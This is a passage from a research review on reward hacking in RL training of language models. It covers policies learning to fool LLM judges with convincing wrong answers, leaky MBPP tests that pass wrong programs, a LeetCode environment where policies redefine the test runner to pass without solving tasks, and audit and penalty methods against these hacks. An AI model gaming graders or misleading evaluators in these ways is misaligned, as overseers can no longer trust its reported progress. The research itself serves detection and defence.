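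Judges with nearly equal AUCs could have quite different plateaus. Against the larger policy, the Qwen3 0.6B judge had an AUC of 0.702 and a plateau of 0.98, while the Llama 3B judge had an AUC of 0.697 and a plateau of 0.80. Policies also fooled the Qwen3 judge in about half as many steps. Against the smaller policy, the Qwen 3B judge had an AUC of 0.844 and a plateau of 0.82, while the Llama 8B judge had an AUC of 0.842 and a plateau of 0.67. Some of these differences could be noise because there were so few runs. The interval for the first difference in plateaus runs from 0.01 to 0.34.

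Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less. Across families, size was a poor predictor, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same policy.

A developer could therefore use AUC to rule out the worst judges but not to estimate how many wrong answers a judge will accept after training. The best judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47% later. Wang limits the finding to judges used without fine-tuning, citing other work in which more accurate mathematical verifiers were still exploited, especially after fine-tuning. The judges in the Meta and Yale experiment were fine-tuned, which may be one reason their test scores predicted so little.

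### The judge or the capability gap

Wang mainly asked what determines how quickly a policy learns to fool a judge. One answer is the capability gap between them, with a policy finding the judge's errors sooner when it is strong relative to the judge. According to Wang, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) takes this view and models oversight success as a function of the difference in task-specific Elo ratings. The other answer is that the judge's own weaknesses determine the speed, whichever policy it faces.

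Comparing a strong judge with a weak one can't settle the matter. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge and its performance declined faster, they had changed both the judge and the gap. Wang therefore compared pairings in which the two accounts make different predictions, and measured the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the policy's accuracy before training. A larger gap means a stronger judge relative to the policy, so on the first account it should delay the onset.

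The smaller policy with the 3B Qwen judge has a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy with the 7B judge has a gap of 1.49. Given its larger gap, the first pairing should have taken at least as long to reach exploitation, but its policy fooled the judge 2.6 times sooner. At a threshold of *h* = 0.5, which Wang had chosen in advance, it was 3.5 times sooner. A faster rate of change per step doesn't explain the result, because at onset the smaller policy had moved only 5.0 to 7.3 nats from its starting point, while the larger one had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats. A second comparison of two pairings, also chosen in advance, gave a result in the same direction.

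Across all 12 pairings, though, the evidence is inconclusive. Time to onset correlated at 0.15 with the gap and 0.51 with AUC alone, and both intervals include zero. The two predictors are also hard to separate because the gap is calculated partly from AUC.

The experiment provides little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. In 11 pairings the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception was the Qwen3 0.6B judge, but it solved 58.5% of the test problems by itself, almost as many as the policy's 61%. Exploitation might still be faster when the policy is much more capable than the judge, and Wang doesn't claim otherwise.

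### What the control runs show

Wang repeated the training with reference answers as the reward, using two runs per policy, to check whether it had been too short for the policies to improve at mathematics. On 500 new problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges came from the judges' rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so the training recipe may have been too weak for it.

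But the judges caused the steep declines. After 150 steps of training on reference answers, the smaller policy was correct on 32% of problems, about the same as at the start. When it was trained with the 1.5B Qwen judge instead, it was correct on 9%.

Early in training, the accuracy of the policy's sampled answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings that Wang examined, most of this rise came from the policy giving its most probable answer more often, which a developer with reference answers might have mistaken for progress. With the 3B judge, the accuracy of the larger policy's sampled answers rose by 23 points, while that of its most probable answers rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The same pattern appeared early in training when reference answers were used as the reward, so it is not a sign of exploitation.

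The study uses one prompt, one set of problems, and no KL penalty. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript, while Wang directed the work and checked the results.

### A blind test of predictors

Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC. Wang used the first eight pairings to compare eight candidate measurements with three simpler ones: AUC, the starting false positive rate and Zhou's risk score. The best candidate measured how steeply the chance of a correct answer rose with the judge's raw score. Its absolute correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the risk score and 0.76 for AUC.

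Wang then fixed the formula, recorded a cryptographic hash of it so that nobody could change it unnoticed, and trained the smaller policy against three new judges. The chosen predictor ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. The predictor's average error in predicting the plateau was 0.19, about twice AUC's.

Ordering three judges correctly doesn't show that AUC is a good predictor, because a random guess would do so one time in six. But the blind test shows that a correlation of 0.95 can mean little when a researcher has picked the best of eight candidate predictors using eight data points. The selected predictor mostly measured the scale of a judge's raw scores, which happened to track exploitability in the first set of judges, so it would have looked like a clear improvement without the blind test.

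### When training didn't learn to exploit the errors

In one experiment, a measurement made before training predicted fairly well where a policy would collect undeserved reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming tasks graded by tests instead of a judge. Each task in MBPP, a public set of short Python problems, has about three tests, and many wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

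Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from a 1.5B model. A task's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. Zhang then trained the same model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with reward from either the original tests or the extra ones. Zhang ran each version five times and had preregistered the main comparisons.

Across tasks, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. On tasks that the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The results were similar in two other model families, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

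The false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. On new tasks, the policy trained on the leaky tests scored 0.20 points below the other policy, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The leaky tests had raised the training reward by 8.4 points, which made progress look better than it was, but they did no measurable harm on average.

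Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives in the first model family and confirmed that 48% contained real errors, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Many of the others had failed because an extra test was faulty or followed a different convention.

In an exploratory analysis, Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to seek new ones. Among the untrained models' programs that passed the original tests, Zhang found the same kinds of wrong output. On the task with the most persistent false positives, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different, so the policy had not settled on one successful trick.

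Part of the explanation is that every passing program receives the same reward, so GRPO favours wrong code only when all the passing programs in a group are wrong. This happened in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one pass.

But Zhou's policies learned to write more convincing wrong answers even though their training distinguished only between accepted and rejected answers. A more important difference may be whether the same error works on many problems. The policies' tidy but faulty arithmetic did. A program that mishandles empty lists can pass when a task's tests omit them, but that error doesn't help on a task whose tests have a different gap. If this is the reason, an audit before training should predict exploitation well when errors are specific to each task and poorly when a policy can learn a general way to win approval.

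Zhang tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short programs. In new runs of 800 steps with the two other families, false positives again showed no increase, but only one of the two experiments had enough statistical power to detect a modest increase. Results might differ for longer programs or more capable models.

### Spending a limited budget of strong checks

Tests can also have flaws that a policy can exploit on every problem. In one environment built on LeetCode programming problems, the policy can define its own function for running the tests, and the grader then uses that function. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a Qwen3-4B policy trained in this environment reached a point where 24% of its programs passed this way without solving the problem. A full set of tests would expose these hacks, but the researchers assume that running it on every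 program is impractical. They ask which programs to check and what reward to give a hack that fails the check.

Under GRPO, a pass is worth more when few other answers in the group pass. If *k* of *K* answers pass and the others all fail with the same reward, the advantage of a pass is

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16, a passing response has a normalized advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if half the group passes and 0.25 if 15 pass. An undetected hack therefore has the most influence in a group with few passes, so Li and colleagues check those groups first.

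If every pass in a group was a hack, giving the hacks the reward for an ordinary failure leaves all the answers with the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that group. The researchers instead give a detected hack 2*b* − *a*, where *a* is the reward for passing and *b* is the reward for failing. In this environment, that is 2(0.5) − 3.5 = −2.5. When a group's only passes are hacks, this exactly reverses the original advantages, so the update discourages the hacks as strongly as it would have encouraged them.

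With a budget for checking about a third of all passing programs, this method brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Under the same penalty and budget rule, 36% to 52% of programs were still hacks late in training when groups were checked in random order, and 46% to 56% were when individual programs were checked at random. The first method also used about half as many checks, because it made fewer of them as fewer hacks passed.

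The same reasoning yields a prediction that a developer can make before continuing a run. The researchers took a sample of answers from the starting policy, identified the hacks with the strong check, and calculated

$$J = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\text{hacks}} A_i$$

using the advantages that a proposed method of checking would produce. A positive *J* means that the next update would push the policy towards hacks on balance. The sign of *J* correctly predicted whether training would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of 16 for which the researchers had preregistered the prediction.

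Unlike accuracy or AUC, this measurement takes the training algorithm into account. It still describes only the starting policy, so it can't reveal a hack that the policy has yet to produce. In these runs, about a quarter of the answers were already hacks. The sign of *J* was also more useful than its size, since one method with better values on the stored samples did worse in training.

A developer would need to start checking early. Wang's policies produced 64 answers per step and usually reached onset within 13 to 50 steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 answers. In 33 of the 42 runs, onset came before accuracy on the sampled answers peaked. Tracking how many wrong answers the judge accepts would have revealed the problem while the policy's accuracy still seemed to be rising.

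Li and colleagues assume that the strong check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. This is reasonable when the check is a full set of tests, but people or a stronger judge would have to check essays and research plans. The LeetCode runs produced 256 programs per step. If half of them passed, checking a third of those over 40 steps would mean reviewing about 1,700 programs, which would take about 280 hours at ten minutes each. A large developer could afford that, but the people checking would also have to be hard to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, evaluators with three minutes per answer accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers.
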